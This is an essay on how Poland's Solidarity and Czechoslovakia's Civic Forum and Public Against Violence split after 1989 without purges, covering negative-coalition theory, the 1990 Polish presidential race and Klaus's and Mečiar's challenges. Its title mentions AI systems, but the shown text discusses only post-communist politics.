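# How the opposition coalitions of 1989 broke up without purges, and whether AI systems could do the same

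## What were the opposition fronts of 1989, and what would have counted as a purge?

Between the spring of 1989 and the summer of 1990, the communist parties of Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria gave up their monopoly on power and allowed contested elections. They mostly faced fronts, broad movements of people with very different politics, rather than conventional parties. Solidarity in Poland had begun in 1980 as a trade union. Civic Forum in the Czech lands and Public Against Violence in Slovakia were founded on the same day in November 1989, during the demonstrations that brought the government down. In Bulgaria, a coalition of new and revived groups called itself the Union of Democratic Forces, and in Hungary, several young parties negotiated together as the Opposition Roundtable. By the end of 1991, all these alliances had split, and former allies were running against each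 other.

The fronts' breakup is not very surprising. Gomez observes in *From Protest to Party*, a comparison of the Polish, Hungarian and Czech oppositions, that the original movements splintered in virtually every post-communist country of the region. But the losers suffered surprisingly little. They lost ministries, party names and often their seats in parliament, but the winners left them free to try again.

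### An alliance against something

A negative coalition is an alliance whose members agree on what they want removed but not on what should replace it. The political scientist Robert Dix used the idea in "Why Revolutions Succeed and Fail", a 1984 article about Latin America. Dix thought that revolutionary movements there succeeded when they united different social classes against the ruling regime, and failed when they did not. In his account, the regime largely creates the coalition itself, through policies that alienate one group after another until moderates who would normally avoid militants join them in a loose alliance.

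In *The Semblance of Democratic Revolution*, Beissinger (2013) adopts the concept of a negative coalition but doubts the mechanism, since many outrageous regimes never face one. He also concedes that nearly all revolutions are negative coalitions to some degree. He expects this to be most pronounced where organisers fill a city square with hundreds of thousands of people within days, because they cannot vet a crowd the way a guerrilla party in the countryside can weed out dissenters and indoctrinate recruits over years. His list of successful revolutions since 1980 classes the Czechoslovak and Bulgarian upheavals of 1989 as urban revolutions of this kind. The list omits Poland and Hungary, where the communists negotiated their way out.

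Beissinger's evidence comes from Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004, when up to a million people gathered in Kyiv to protest against a falsified presidential election. In a national survey in March 2005, only 34 per cent of those who had protested on the winning side wanted a multiparty system, and 38 per cent opposed one. They fell into three camps of roughly equal size on the main issues of Ukrainian politics, such as privatisation, NATO and the status of Russian, but 93 per cent of them rated the outgoing president, Leonid Kuchma, 3 or less out of 10. In a later summary for general readers, Beissinger writes that the coalition unravelled soon after it reached its goal, and that the people it had removed from power were eventually voted back into office.

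This may not carry over to 1989, because the survey took place fifteen years later, in another country, and it describes the crowd, while the splits of 1990 and 1991 began among leaders. No survey of comparable detail exists for the crowds of 1989, but the available evidence points the same way. In *Owners, Rulers, and Rebels*, which compares 1989 with revolutions in the Third World, Goodwin cites a district-by-district study of the Polish election of June 1989. Solidarity's share of the vote did not depend much on how strong its organisation had been in a district. It rose with the proportion of voters who rejected a separate list of unopposed communist candidates, which is about as direct a measure of voting against something as an election can give.

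Goodwin also explains why hostility could hold so many different people together. A communist state owned or planned nearly the whole economy, so people blamed it for bad harvests, empty shops and wage disputes alike. In a market economy, they would have blamed employers, banks or bad luck for some of these problems. The result was a movement like Civic Forum, whose members ranged from the neo-Trotskyist Petr Uhl to the deeply conservative Catholic Václav Benda, who probably could not have agreed on a budget.

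The members of these coalitions shared more than an enemy. All the oppositions of 1989 were patriotic, because the governments they faced owed their existence to the Soviet Union. Beissinger found something similar in Ukraine, where 92 per cent of the protesters on the winning side named Ukrainian as their native language, compared with 31 per cent of the revolution's opponents. A negative coalition lacks a common programme, but its members may well share a language, a flag and many old friendships, and those do not disappear when the alliance breaks up.

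### From the round tables to the first elections

After a wave of strikes in the summer of 1988, Poland's communist government agreed to negotiate with Solidarity, which it had suppressed under martial law in December 1981, and the two sides reached a deal in April 1989. Their talks were the first of the round tables, the negotiations in which communist governments and oppositions agreed terms for elections. The deal allowed a partly free vote that June, with about two-thirds of the seats in the lower house, the Sejm, reserved for the communists and their allies. Solidarity won all of the 35 per cent open to it, according to the overview of the period at civilresistance.info, and within months its adviser Tadeusz Mazowiecki was prime minister. In Hungary the opposition groups joined forces early in 1989 and negotiated with the ruling party from June to September, although two of the three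 main groups refused to sign the result. The Czechoslovak government offered its dissidents no such talks. Riot police broke up a student demonstration in Prague on 17 November, Civic Forum and Public Against Violence formed two days later, and the communists gave way after about ten days of protest. The playwright Václav Havel became president on 29 December. Hungary held its founding election, the first competitive vote after the dictatorship, in March and April 1990. Czechoslovakia held its own on 8 and 9 June, and Bulgaria on 10 and 17 June. Observers from the International Foundation for Electoral Systems (IFES) called the Bulgarian vote the country's first competitive multiparty election in fifty-seven years.

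The fronts differed a good deal in age, and in how long they outlived their first election.

| Country | Front | Founded | Founding election | Split | Main successor parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Solidarity | 1980, as a trade union | June 1989 (partly free) | 1990 | Centre Agreement, Democratic Union, Liberal Democratic Congress, Christian National Union |
| Czech lands | Civic Forum | 19 November 1989 | 8–9 June 1990 | February 1991 | Civic Democratic Party, Civic Movement |
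| Slovakia | Public Against Violence | 19 November 1989 | 8–9 June 1990 | Spring 1991 | Movement for a Democratic Slovakia, Civic Democratic Union |
| Hungary | Opposition Roundtable | Early 1989 | March–April 1990 | September 1989 | None new; its members were already parties: Hungarian Democratic Forum, Alliance of Free Democrats, Fidesz |
| Bulgaria | Union of Democratic Forces | December 1989 | 10 and 17 June 1990 | 1991 | Union of Democratic Forces (the part that kept the name), UDF–Centre, UDF–Liberals |

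Hungary fits the pattern only loosely. Its opposition consisted of separate organisations from the start, and the Roundtable coordinated them for only a few months, so they split before the founding election rather than after it. Bulgaria differs in another way, because the communists won its founding election under a new name.

Elsewhere the first vote was more a verdict on the old regime than a choice between programmes. The University of Strathclyde's *Elections in Czechoslovakia* gives Civic Forum 53.2 per cent of the Czech vote for the lower federal chamber and Public Against Violence 32.5 per cent of the Slovak vote, with the communists a little under 14 per cent in both. Together the two fronts had a majority in the federal parliament. Jan Urban, who led Civic Forum's list of candidates, recalled in Radio Prague International's *What was crucial was the hidden conflict with Havel*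 (2020) that he and his colleagues saw the vote "more as a plebiscite", a continuation of the rebellion. A front can win a plebiscite without deciding anything about taxes or privatisation, but it cannot govern for long that way. Civic Forum had to start governing within weeks of its founding, before it had worked out any procedure for settling disputes among its members.

### A test that a country could fail

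A purge occurs when the faction that has gained control of the state kills, imprisons, exiles or bans its former partners. Older people in these countries had seen this happen. After the Second World War the communists governed in coalition with peasant parties and socialists, in what they too called fronts, and then purged them. Nikola Petkov, a leader of Bulgaria's Agrarians, sat in the coalition cabinet until 1945. In 1947 the government banned his party and hanged him. Stanisław Mikołajczyk, who led the Polish peasant party and had been deputy prime minister, fled abroad that autumn to escape arrest.

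A country had a purge if, after its 1989 opposition front split, the faction that controlled the state killed, jailed, exiled or banned its former allies. One clear case is enough, such as imprisoning a rival from the old front for his politics or striking a successor party off the ballot. Election defeats, dismissals from ministries, and quarrels over who keeps the movement's name and offices do not count.

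Hostility between parties does not count as a purge either, though there was a lot of it. Gomez recounts that in the Hungarian campaign of 1990, the Democratic Forum portrayed the Free Democrats as a party of former communists with leftist sympathies, and the Free Democrats answered that the Forum had been cooperating with the communists all along. Rivals who say such things may still leave each other at liberty, so the test has to be what governments did.

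Lustration is harder to classify. It means screening people for past work with the communist secret police or party and excluding those who did such work from certain offices. A lustration law jails nobody and bans no party, but a government could use one to remove a rival. Whether any government did so is a factual question that the definition of a purge cannot settle.

A faction also has to control the state before it can be credited with not using it against rivals. In Poland the communists at first kept the interior and defence ministries, and General Wojciech Jaruzelski, who had imposed martial law, stayed on as president. Solidarity's leaders could hardly have jailed each other in the autumn of 1989 even if they had wanted to, so their restraint counts only from 1990, as those posts changed hands. In Bulgaria restraint counts from late 1991, when the part of the Union of Democratic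 Forces that had kept the name won an election and formed a government. In Czechoslovakia it counts almost from the beginning, because the fronts were already in office.

### Peace with the communists and peace among the victors

Most writing about the peacefulness of 1989 concerns the conflict between the communists and the opposition as a whole, rather than conflicts within the opposition. Goodwin gathers the usual explanations. Mikhail Gorbachev had made it clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the region's governments. Some communists, especially in Poland, saw elections as a tactical retreat and expected to do well enough to share power. Many no longer believed they had a right to rule. They also had reason to doubt that soldiers would fire on very large crowds.

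These reasons explain why the outgoing rulers did not shoot, but they have little to do with how their successors would treat one another a year later, when there was no Soviet-backed regime left to unite against and a working state to fight over. Goodwin stresses that the communist governments never lost control of the means of violence and lacked only the will to use them, so whoever took over would inherit police forces that still functioned. He also expected trouble among the victors, because conflicts of class and nationality hidden by shared anger tend to surface once the old regime is gone. He could see this happening throughout the region as he wrote.

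The Romanian revolution shows why it helps to distinguish a peaceful change of regime from peace among the victors. The old regime fought, with armed clashes in Bucharest in December 1989, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu and his wife were dead by the end of the month. That violence was over the removal of a ruler, and it can occur with or without a violent quarrel among the victors, just as such a quarrel can follow a peaceful change of regime.

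Still, they are not completely independent. Gomez argues that where relations between regime and opposition had been bitter, as in Poland after martial law, the opposition's heirs would not govern with the former communists and so had to keep forming coalitions with each other. He thinks this weakened their parties and made their arguments worse. The need for these coalitions also gave Polish politicians a practical reason not to destroy a rival whose votes they might need next year, though this is an inference from his argument, not his own claim.

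The idea of a negative coalition doesn't explain why the fronts broke up gently. Dix used it to explain why revolutions succeed, and Beissinger used it to explain why the governments that follow them are unstable. If anything, one would expect a harsh break-up from allies who share so little.

Three conditions might explain why the fronts broke up without purges. The first is elections. A losing faction may accept a result because it expects to do better by waiting for the next vote than by fighting, which makes the election self-enforcing. The second is an external anchor, meaning an outside state or organisation that can reward peaceful competition and punish a seizure of power. The third is the absence of an armed faction, meaning a member with its own fighters or with part of the army or police loyal to it rather than to the office. All three seem to have been present in Central Europe,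 so we cannot tell from the peaceful cases alone which of them mattered. The comparison has to include places where at least one was missing.

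## How did Solidarity split in Poland?

Solidarity won more completely than any other opposition front, and within a year its leaders were campaigning against each other. In June 1989 it won all 161 seats open to it in the 460-member Sejm and 99 of the 100 seats in the Senate, an upper house that the round table had revived and whose seats were all freely contested. Słodkowska writes in *U progu zmiany ustrojowej*, a 2023 edition of the transcripts of a Solidarity conference, that Solidarity's candidates drew two to three times as much support as their competitors. In the first round, most of the communists and their allies failed to win even the seats that the round-table deal had reserved for them.

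Neither side had planned for this. The communists' guaranteed majority depended on small satellite parties, whose deputies now began to waver. Solidarity's leaders feared that shutting the communists out altogether might provoke a military crackdown (CHNM, *Solidarity Comes to Power*), so they accepted General Jaruzelski as president. Chenoweth (2005), who directed the Committee in Support of Solidarity from 1981 to 1988 and writes as a partisan of the trade union, adds that they pressed some of their own deputies to spoil their ballots so that he would be elected. In August Lech Wałęsa, the Gdańsk electrician who chaired the union, persuaded two of the satellite parties to change sides. *Geneza rządu Tadeusza Mazowieckiego* (Nałęcz 2019) notes that political scientists who write about the period all credit this manoeuvre with making Tadeusz Mazowiecki's government possible. The cabinet combined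 Solidarity, its two new partners and several communists, who kept control of the army and the police for the time being.

### The quarrel between Wałęsa and Mazowiecki

Wałęsa took no post in the government, and Mazowiecki, who owed him the job of prime minister, did not intend to take instructions from him. Mazowiecki promised early on that he would not be a figurehead. Witwicki (2008), in *Wybory prezydenta Rzeczypospolitej Polskiej w Toruniu w 1990 r*, a study of the 1990 presidential election in Toruń, thinks Mazowiecki aimed this promise more at Wałęsa than at the communists. In September 1989 Wałęsa made Jarosław Kaczyński editor of *Tygodnik Solidarność*, the union's weekly. Mazowiecki had once edited it and had another candidate in mind. The paper had supported the government until then, but under Kaczyński it regularly attacked the cabinet for being slow and called for "acceleration".

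The government had begun a drastic market reform under the finance minister, Leszek Balcerowicz, and in December 1989 the Sejm had struck the communist party's "leading role" out of the constitution. But countries that had started later were overtaking Poland. By the spring of 1990 Czechoslovakia had a former dissident as president, while Poland's president was still General Jaruzelski, who had imposed martial law. Witwicki thinks that most Poles could tolerate Jaruzelski in 1989 but found it increasingly hard to do so in 1990.

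Chenoweth instead argues that the government imposed its market reform on the workers without consulting their union, and then gave the official union federation of the martial law years equal standing in negotiations. Poles who wanted the communists out faster and those who wanted to keep factories open could therefore both be angry with Mazowiecki, and Wałęsa appealed to both groups.

On 7 April 1990 Kaczyński announced that Wałęsa would run for president, and Wałęsa confirmed it a few days later. In mid-May Kaczyński founded Centre Agreement, a party that took in members of tiny right-wing groups and free-market liberals from Gdańsk. They shared a belief that the system had to change quickly, which made the new party itself look a little like a negative coalition. Gomez notes that Wałęsa was unenthusiastic about the party, although it existed to support him.

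That same month Wałęsa said he was back from his "political holiday". *Gazeta Wyborcza*, the daily that Solidarity had launched for the 1989 campaign, reported his reasoning on 14 May: "If there is calm at the top, there is war at the bottom." He therefore encouraged his listeners to fight, and the quarrel became known as the "war at the top". He seems to have meant that open competition between leaders was safer than a false unity that left ordinary people to fight it out. His supporters thought Solidarity's break-up into rival parties was natural and even useful, while Mazowiecki's wanted to keep one broad movement that stood for the "Solidarity ethos". Wałęsa never softened his view, and Chenoweth reports that years later he told an audience in New York, "After 1989, we had to destroy Solidarity."

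Each view suited the people who held it, since a prime minister gains from a united movement behind him and a rival outside the government gains from breaking it up. By the autumn of 1990, when Wałęsa's side had the upper hand, the two camps had partly swapped positions. Witwicki found that in Toruń the deputy Jan Wyrowiński, a Mazowiecki supporter, proposed splitting Solidarity's parliamentary club into several. Alicja Grześkowiak, a senator who sided with Wałęsa, defended its unity.

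The Solidarity name was still worth fighting over. Anyone with fifteen signatures could stand in the local elections of May 1990. Country Studies, a reference work, counts 1,140 groups and "parties" that registered. Most did badly. The Solidarity-backed local Citizens' Committees, which sponsored about a third of the candidates, did much better. Whoever controlled the committees would have a national campaign organisation ready for the next election.

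### A movement that could not expel its members

The committees had begun as a way to fight one election. In April 1989 the union's leaders handed the campaign to a national Citizens' Committee, a body of advisers. Wałęsa had appointed them in 1987, but three of them, including Bronisław Geremek, had in practice chosen the members. Local committees then formed all over the country. Słodkowska lists their founders as branches of the workers' and farmers' unions, Catholic intellectuals' clubs, chaplaincies and various anti-communist circles. By the lowest estimates the local committees had more than 150,000 volunteers. After the election they kept their offices open, took up people's complaints, distributed independent newspapers and hosted meetings with the new deputies. By the autumn of 1989 they were becoming independent of the union.

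This left a large movement with nobody in charge. Chenoweth points out that nobody had elected the committees and that their only tie was to Wałęsa's name. Once the candidates were in parliament, neither they nor the people who had nominated them answered to any organisation, and they had never agreed on a programme. He thinks the union should have chosen its candidates through internal elections, though he probably overestimates how well it could have run a national campaign with about a quarter of its former membership. But his description of how the national committee formed fits that of Słodkowska, who isn't arguing for such elections.

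*The Party That Never Was* (Grabowski, 1996) compares Poland with the young democracies of southern Europe and Latin America. In many of those, an early surplus of political groups gave way within a few years to larger parties with roots in society. The Citizens' Committees were the obvious basis for such a party in Poland, but they never became one.

The attempt to take over the committees shows how little any leader could do to his opponents inside the movement. In February 1990 Wałęsa put Zdzisław Najder, who had just returned from exile, in charge of the national committee. Najder wanted to use it to build a party system and brought in people from several political camps. Geremek and Zbigniew Bujak, who had been running the committee, took this as an attempt to push them aside, and the dispute grew worse when Wałęsa dismissed the committee's secretary, Henryk Wujec. Mazowiecki appealed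 to the local committees to form the basis of a "great Polish alliance" and to give his government's policy political support. Some activists signed a petition asking Wałęsa to dissolve the national committee.

On 24 June Wałęsa attacked Jerzy Turowicz, the editor of a respected Catholic weekly, at a meeting of the committee. Sixty-three members left afterwards. On 30 June, at a conference of committee representatives, most delegates rejected Bujak's plan for a federation and sided with Wałęsa. About two weeks later Bujak, the writer Adam Michnik and others founded the Citizens' Movement for Democratic Action, known by its Polish initials as ROAD, and most of the sixty-three joined it.

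Wałęsa could dismiss the secretary of a committee he had appointed. He had no such power over deputies or local activists, because a movement can only expel people if it has membership rules, someone to apply them, and something valuable to take away. A deputy who left Solidarity's club kept their seat in the Sejm. Grześkowiak, defending the club's unity in October 1990, asked colleagues who would not vote with the club to resign from it, according to Witwicki, which suggests that she could not make them leave.

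This made leaving easy, which helps explain why the losers of June walked out and started a party instead of staying to fight for control. It explains less about why the winners left them alone afterwards. A leader who wants to punish his rivals but cannot use party discipline may be more tempted to use the police once he controls the state.

### The presidential election of November and December 1990

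In September 1990 the Sejm voted to cut short Jaruzelski's term and prepared for a direct presidential election. Catholic clergy tried three times between July and September to reconcile Wałęsa and Mazowiecki. At the second meeting Mazowiecki offered to propose a compromise candidate if Wałęsa would stand aside, but Wałęsa refused. Mazowiecki hesitated to run and declared his candidacy only on 4 October, after Wałęsa had addressed more than a hundred public meetings. Wałęsa's campaign later collected 650,000 signatures, though it needed only 100,000.

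The campaign was nasty. Mazowiecki's supporters predicted a dictatorship under Wałęsa, and Michnik compared the regime he might set up to Perón's in Argentina. Mazowiecki's broadcasts showed Wałęsa with an axe, cutting Poland off from western Europe. Wałęsa's team adopted the axe for its own cartoon, in which he chopped through the "thick line" that Mazowiecki had said he would draw under the communist past. Some people spread a rumour, meant as an accusation, that Mazowiecki was secretly of Jewish descent. The literary historian Artur Hutnikiewicz wrote in a Toruń newspaper that Wałęsa bore historic responsibility for a mad slogan of all against all.

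Few people paid attention to Stanisław Tymiński, a businessman who had returned from abroad with no party behind him. At the end of October he was polling at 2 per cent. Then television began to carry the candidates' advertisements, and his attacks on the political elite and vague promises of wealth became popular with voters who were suffering from the reforms.

| Candidate | Background | First round, 25 November | Run-off, 9 December |
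|---|---|---|---|
| Lech Wałęsa | Chairman of Solidarity, backed by Centre Agreement | 39.96% | 74.25% |
| Stanisław Tymiński | Independent | 23.10% | 25.75% |
| Tadeusz Mazowiecki | Prime minister, backed by ROAD | 18.08% | – |
| Włodzimierz Cimoszewicz | Communist successor party | 9.21% | – |
| Roman Bartoszcze | Polish Peasant Party | 7.15% | – |
| Leszek Moczulski | Confederation of Independent Poland | 2.50% | – |

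Mazowiecki came third in a contest that most people had expected to be between him and Wałęsa, and the next day he announced that his government would resign. About a week later, at the beginning of December, ROAD and then Mazowiecki himself reluctantly endorsed Wałęsa for the run-off, which put the two halves of Solidarity on the same side again, against Tymiński. Mazowiecki risked little by endorsing Wałęsa, who already led by 28 points in the polls, and Tymiński had accused Mazowiecki of treason during the campaign. Even so, Mazowiecki had spent two months warning the country that Wałęsa was a would-be dictator before asking his own voters to elect him.

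Wałęsa took office on 22 December. Jan Krzysztof Bielecki, another liberal, replaced Mazowiecki as prime minister in January 1991 and changed policy little. Mazowiecki's supporters formed the Democratic Union. Gomez dates the party to before the presidential vote, but ROAD and a smaller conservative group, the Forum of the Democratic Right, merged into it only in May 1991. Mazowiecki became its chairman, won a seat in the Sejm that October and kept it for ten years.

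Nobody killed, jailed or exiled a former ally in this contest, and nobody banned a party that had come out of Solidarity. Candidates needed 100,000 signatures, which kept some opposition veterans off the ballot, among them Kornel Morawiecki, the founder of the underground group Fighting Solidarity. But the rule applied to everyone, and it did not stop the eventual winner's main rival. Wujec lost a committee post but remained free to organise against the man who had dismissed him. Probably the worst use of state power came five days before the run-off, when state television, which Mazowiecki's government controlled, broadcast damaging allegations about the family life of Tymiński, who had never belonged to Solidarity. He later won a defamation case over them.

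### From 29 lists to defeat

Solidarity kept dividing after the presidential election. The trade union, the Liberal Democratic Congress, the Christian National Union, a Solidarity peasant party and several Christian democratic groups all ran separately in the parliamentary election of October 1991. Twenty-nine lists won seats. The union, which had backed the candidates who won by a landslide in 1989, won 27 of the 460 seats.

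The electoral law was partly to blame, since it used proportional representation and set no minimum share of the vote. Gomez reports that nine lists would still have won seats with an ordinary 5 per cent threshold, so he does not think the rules explain everything. But his figure is based on votes cast without a threshold. With one, some of the small parties would presumably have merged before the election, and some voters would have given up on them.

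The parties that came out of Solidarity now had to form coalition governments. Jan Olszewski of Centre Agreement led one from December 1991 until June 1992, when it fell amid an uproar over a list of alleged secret police informers. Hanna Suchocka of the Democratic Union led the next. Her partners quarrelled so much that she had to make a deal with the Democratic Left Alliance, the ex-communists' electoral coalition, to pass her mass privatisation programme. In 1993 she lost a vote of confidence, and Wałęsa dissolved parliament.

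The new election had a threshold, which badly hurt the divided right. The ex-communist Democratic Left Alliance came first with 20 per cent. It governed with the Polish Peasant Party, which came second with 15 per cent and was heir to one of the satellite parties that Wałęsa had won over in 1989. Three years after the war at the top, Mazowiecki's Democratic Union won seats again. A new bloc that Wałęsa had put together also got in, as did the Union of Labour, a small left-wing party of Solidarity veterans and former communists. The trade union's list fell just short with 4.9 per cent. Every Christian-national party missed the threshold, including Kaczyński's Centre Agreement, which had done so much to make Wałęsa president.

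The political scientist Marek Migalski, whom Witwicki quotes, thinks history has proved Wałęsa's camp right about the break-up. Poland did get the competing parties they had wanted, though within four years the people they had removed were leading the government again.

### Did hatred of the communists keep forcing the heirs together?

Gomez uses the economist Albert Hirschman's terms "exit", "voice" and "loyalty" to explain why Solidarity's heirs kept splitting after they had gone their separate ways. People who lose a struggle for control of a movement can fall into line or leave. Leaving settles the quarrel over who runs the organisation. But a new party still needs partners to govern, and it won't govern with the ex-communists because of the old bitterness towards them, which Gomez calls the regime divide. It therefore ends up in a cabinet with the colleagues it left, arguing about the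 same things. The concessions that hold the coalition together anger part of each member party, and that part leaves as well.

The best evidence for this comes from two decisions by Mazowiecki's party. In 1993 Aleksander Kwaśniewski, the leader of the Democratic Left Alliance, invited the Democratic Union to join him in government. The two parties had similar positions on abortion, foreign policy and relations with the Church, and Kwaśniewski hoped that a Solidarity partner would reassure the West. The Democratic Union refused because of his party's past, and the Union of Labour turned down a similar offer. In 1997 the Democratic Union's successor, the Freedom Union, was again close to the ex-communists on several issues, but it chose to govern with Solidarity Electoral Action, an alliance of more than thirty conservative and Christian groups that the trade union had assembled. The partners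 fought constantly, and the Freedom Union walked out in 2000. Both then broke into new parties, including Civic Platform and Law and Justice.

In Hungary, where the last years of communism had been milder, the liberal Free Democrats accepted an offer from the ex-communists in 1994, and the parties then settled into two fairly stable blocs. Communist Poland and Hungary are usually classed as the same comparatively permissive type of regime, so Gomez uses martial law to explain why they diverged. That seems reasonable, since many who refused Kwaśniewski's invitation could remember the arrests of 1981.

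The argument explains other parts of the Polish story less well. It does not account for the first split, because in 1990 Wałęsa and Mazowiecki were quarrelling inside one movement while the ex-communists' candidate won 9 per cent of the vote. Mazowiecki had also governed with communist ministers, and Suchocka had relied on ex-communist votes, so the taboo seems to have applied mainly to formal coalitions once Solidarity was in charge. The divide also failed to bring Solidarity's heirs into government together in 1993, when they went into opposition and the ex-communists governed with the peasant party.

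Gomez also compares only three countries, explaining their outcomes by how far an opposition could organise before 1989 and how deep the regime divide was. Poland had an organised opposition and a deep divide, Hungary an organised opposition and a shallow divide, and the Czech lands a weakly organised opposition and a deep divide. With only one country for each combination, anything else peculiar to Poland could explain the outcome there. One possibility is the direct election of the president, which had Wałęsa and Mazowiecki competing for an office they could not share. In Hungary, by contrast, the liberals had argued for a president chosen by parliament, and voters backed them in a referendum in November 1989.

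The need for coalition partners may have given Polish politicians a reason to spare their rivals, but it probably mattered more after 1991 than before. When Wałęsa became president, he had just won three-quarters of the vote, and a new parliamentary election was less than a year away. He could not have known that candidates from 29 lists would win seats in it, or that his former allies would need one another's votes for most of the decade.

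## How did Civic Forum and Public Against Violence split in Czechoslovakia?

Civic Forum and Public Against Violence both split in early 1991, less than eighteen months after they were founded, whereas Solidarity was ten years old when it broke up. In each Czechoslovak movement, an ambitious minister had challenged the founders. Václav Klaus, the finance minister, won the leadership of Civic Forum in Prague. Vladimír Mečiar, the Slovak premier, tried to take over Public Against Violence in Bratislava but failed, and his colleagues then removed him from office. Both men won the next election and negotiated the division of the country.

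### A movement for everybody

According to Národní archiv (2021), the Czech national archive, the Forum was broad because its founders were weak. Havel and the others who met on 19 November 1989 belonged to a small opposition with shallow roots in society. They did not want the public to take the Forum for a dissidents' club, so they tried to bring in all the main social groups, the churches and even the parties that the communists had permitted. Gomez adds that the dissidents were mostly writers, journalists, legal scholars, historians and philosophers, and needed people who understood the economy. They recruited from the "grey zone" of academics and technical experts who had neither joined the Communist Party nor opposed it. Klaus, an economist, had also not belonged to the opposition before 1989.

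Civic Forum campaigned in 1990 with the slogan "Parties are for party members – the Civic Forum for everybody", which Gjuričová quotes in *Czech experience with the transformation of civic movements into political parties*. The slogan suited the June 1990 election, which was in effect a plebiscite but also gave the Forum a majority in the Czech parliament. Its deputies then had to pass laws on matters about which they had promised voters very little.

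Civic Forum's members soon disagreed about the economy. Klaus and other free-market liberals wanted to privatise quickly. Their opponents, who included former dissidents and former communists, tended to prefer an economy with both public and private ownership. Many of them also thought the Forum should stay ideologically open until the country had agreed on its basic democratic and legal institutions.

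The argument about the economy was also about how to run the Forum. Klaus thought a centralised party would support economic reform better than a loose movement could, and Gjuričová also counts the Forum's decentralised structure as a burden. A finance minister with painful laws to pass needs deputies who will vote as agreed. But Mazowiecki, who was also in office, had wanted to keep a broad movement, so holding office did not alone determine which side people took.

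### Klaus becomes chairman

In September 1990, 33 federal deputies and 33 members of the Czech parliament formed the Interparliamentary Club of the Democratic Right, led by Klaus. It called for radical privatisation and wanted to make the Forum a conservative party. The club announced its principles on 12 October, and the next day the Forum's delegates met at Hostivař, in Prague, to elect a chairman.

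The delegates elected Klaus leader of the Forum by 115 votes to 52, although most people had expected them to choose Martin Palouš. Palouš was close to Havel, the Forum's council had endorsed him, and Pavel Rychetský, another candidate from the centre, had withdrawn before the vote. Palouš's supporters argued that the leader should be someone who had resisted the communist regime. Klaus told the delegates that the Forum's future should come from the people below, not from the views of a limited group at the centre.

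Gomez attributes the result to the Forum's regional managers, many of whom felt cut off from the dissidents who ran the movement in Prague. Klaus had spent the weeks before the vote building support among these managers. The founders had recruited widely because they knew they were few, and within a year the recruits outnumbered them.

In December, Klaus's opponents in parliament set up the Liberal Club under the foreign minister, Jiří Dienstbier, to keep the Forum a broad movement. Ninety members of the federal parliament supported it, and a smaller club of social democrats sided with it. Klaus was chairman and had most of the regional organisation behind him, but more of the federal deputies backed his opponents. Early in 1991 Klaus announced that he wanted to turn the Forum into a right-wing party with paid-up members, and the liberals set out to stop him.

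### The terms of separation

The Forum could have become Klaus's party or split in two. Pšeja (2004), in *Občanská demokratická strana jako hlavní „dědic“ OF a „agens“ stranického systému ČR*, thinks a split suited Klaus's side better because it gave them a party whose members largely agreed with one another and which already had the beginnings of a local organisation. On 23 February 1991 an extraordinary assembly, which Pšeja calls a "farewell" one, adopted the "Lány agreements" and divided the Forum into the Civic Democratic Party and the Civic Movement. Those who had entered the Forum as members of the small Civic Democratic Alliance became a separate third party, also on the right.

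Neither of the two main successors took the Forum's name, so they avoided the kind of fight that Solidarity's successors had over its name. They also kept a point of contact, a coordinating committee that the Forum's council set up in early March. The Civic Democrats sent five people to it, including Klaus and his two deputies.

The deputies kept their seats and chose their own parties. Klaus's party began with 39 deputies in the federal parliament, about a third of the Forum's members there, and 33 in the Czech parliament, about a quarter. Others joined the Civic Movement or smaller groups, or sat as independents. The Social Democrats had won no seats in 1990, but in April 1991 they announced that six deputies had joined them, according to Innes in *The Break-up of Czechoslovakia*.

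Klaus won much more support within the organisation. Gomez reports that he left with the backing of most of the Forum's regional delegates, and that his new party grew to almost 20,000 members within months. The Civic Movement refused to call itself a party and kept its membership rules loose. By then, little of the mass movement may have been left to divide. *Czechoslovakia*, a report published at the time by the Australian left-wing weekly Green Left, quotes Adam Novak, a critic of Klaus, who thought the Forum now existed only "as a group of members of parliament and a paid apparatus".

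Both camps stayed in government. Klaus remained federal finance minister and Dienstbier foreign minister, while Petr Pithart of the Civic Movement went on leading the Czech government. Klaus said at first that the two parties would govern together until the 1992 election, but by July 1991 he had declared their cooperation over. Pšeja dates the final break to the turn of the year. The Civic Democrats accused the Civic Movement of being vague, too intellectual and unable to run a state. The Civic Movement replied that the Civic Democrats were arrogant and cared only about their own interests. Yet according to Pšeja, three of the five Civic Democrats who served in the Czech government before the election joined only in the government's last six months. Klaus's party was therefore taking more posts in Pithart's cabinet at about the time it came to see the Civic Movement as its main opponent.

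Many of the Forum's voters did not follow either successor party, although *Democratic Czechoslovakia (1989-1992)* reports that most people saw the Forum's end as necessary and inevitable. Klaus had won control of the organisation by February 1991, while its voters were still undecided. Early that year, those most in favour of economic reform had divided almost evenly between the two new parties. Innes cites polls from mid-1991 in which fewer than half of the Forum's supporters identified with either one.

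### Public Against Violence loses its premier

Public Against Violence had already lost one wing before the first election, when Ján Čarnogurský, a Catholic dissident, left early in 1990 to found the Christian Democratic Movement. The Slovak front still came first in June, but its deputy chairman, Ján Budaj, withdrew from politics on election night because of past contacts with the secret police. The front had only 48 of the 150 seats in the Slovak parliament, so Mečiar, its choice for premier, had to govern with Čarnogurský's party and a smaller one. In the local elections that November, the Christian Democrats overtook the front, with 27 per cent of the vote to its 20.

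Fedor Gál, the sociologist who led the front, disliked hierarchies as much as the dissidents in Prague did, but he thought a movement that had chosen a premier should be able to approve his decisions and hold him to account. Mečiar, the premier, often ignored the front. Its agreed programme had five "pillars" of equal weight. Innes explains that Mečiar wanted to put the Slovak national question ahead of the other four because he believed it was winning votes for the Christian Democrats. He also had doubts about the federal economic reform. His colleagues feared that he would provoke a clash with the Czechs, but until the spring most of the public saw him as a hard-working premier who was carrying out the front's programme.

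On 23 February 1991, the day Civic Forum voted to divide, Mečiar tried to take over the leadership of Public Against Violence at its congress. Gál defeated him, refused to turn the movement into a party, and warned against populists who exploited national feeling to gain power. In March Mečiar walked out of a leadership meeting and formed a faction called Public Against Violence – For a Democratic Slovakia. His supporters accused Gál of being too close to Prague, while Gál's side accused Mečiar of wanting an independent Slovakia and working with communists.

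Most of the front's leaders then sided with the Christian Democrats to remove Mečiar. He lost the premiership on 23 April, and Čarnogurský replaced him. Four days later Mečiar's faction became a separate party, the Movement for a Democratic Slovakia. The front's leaders had dismissed their most popular politician and left him free to attack the government from outside. Innes calls the dismissal political suicide, and the danger was visible beforehand. By 20 April newspapers had reported that 42 per cent of Slovaks would vote for Mečiar's group and 1 per cent for what remained of the front.

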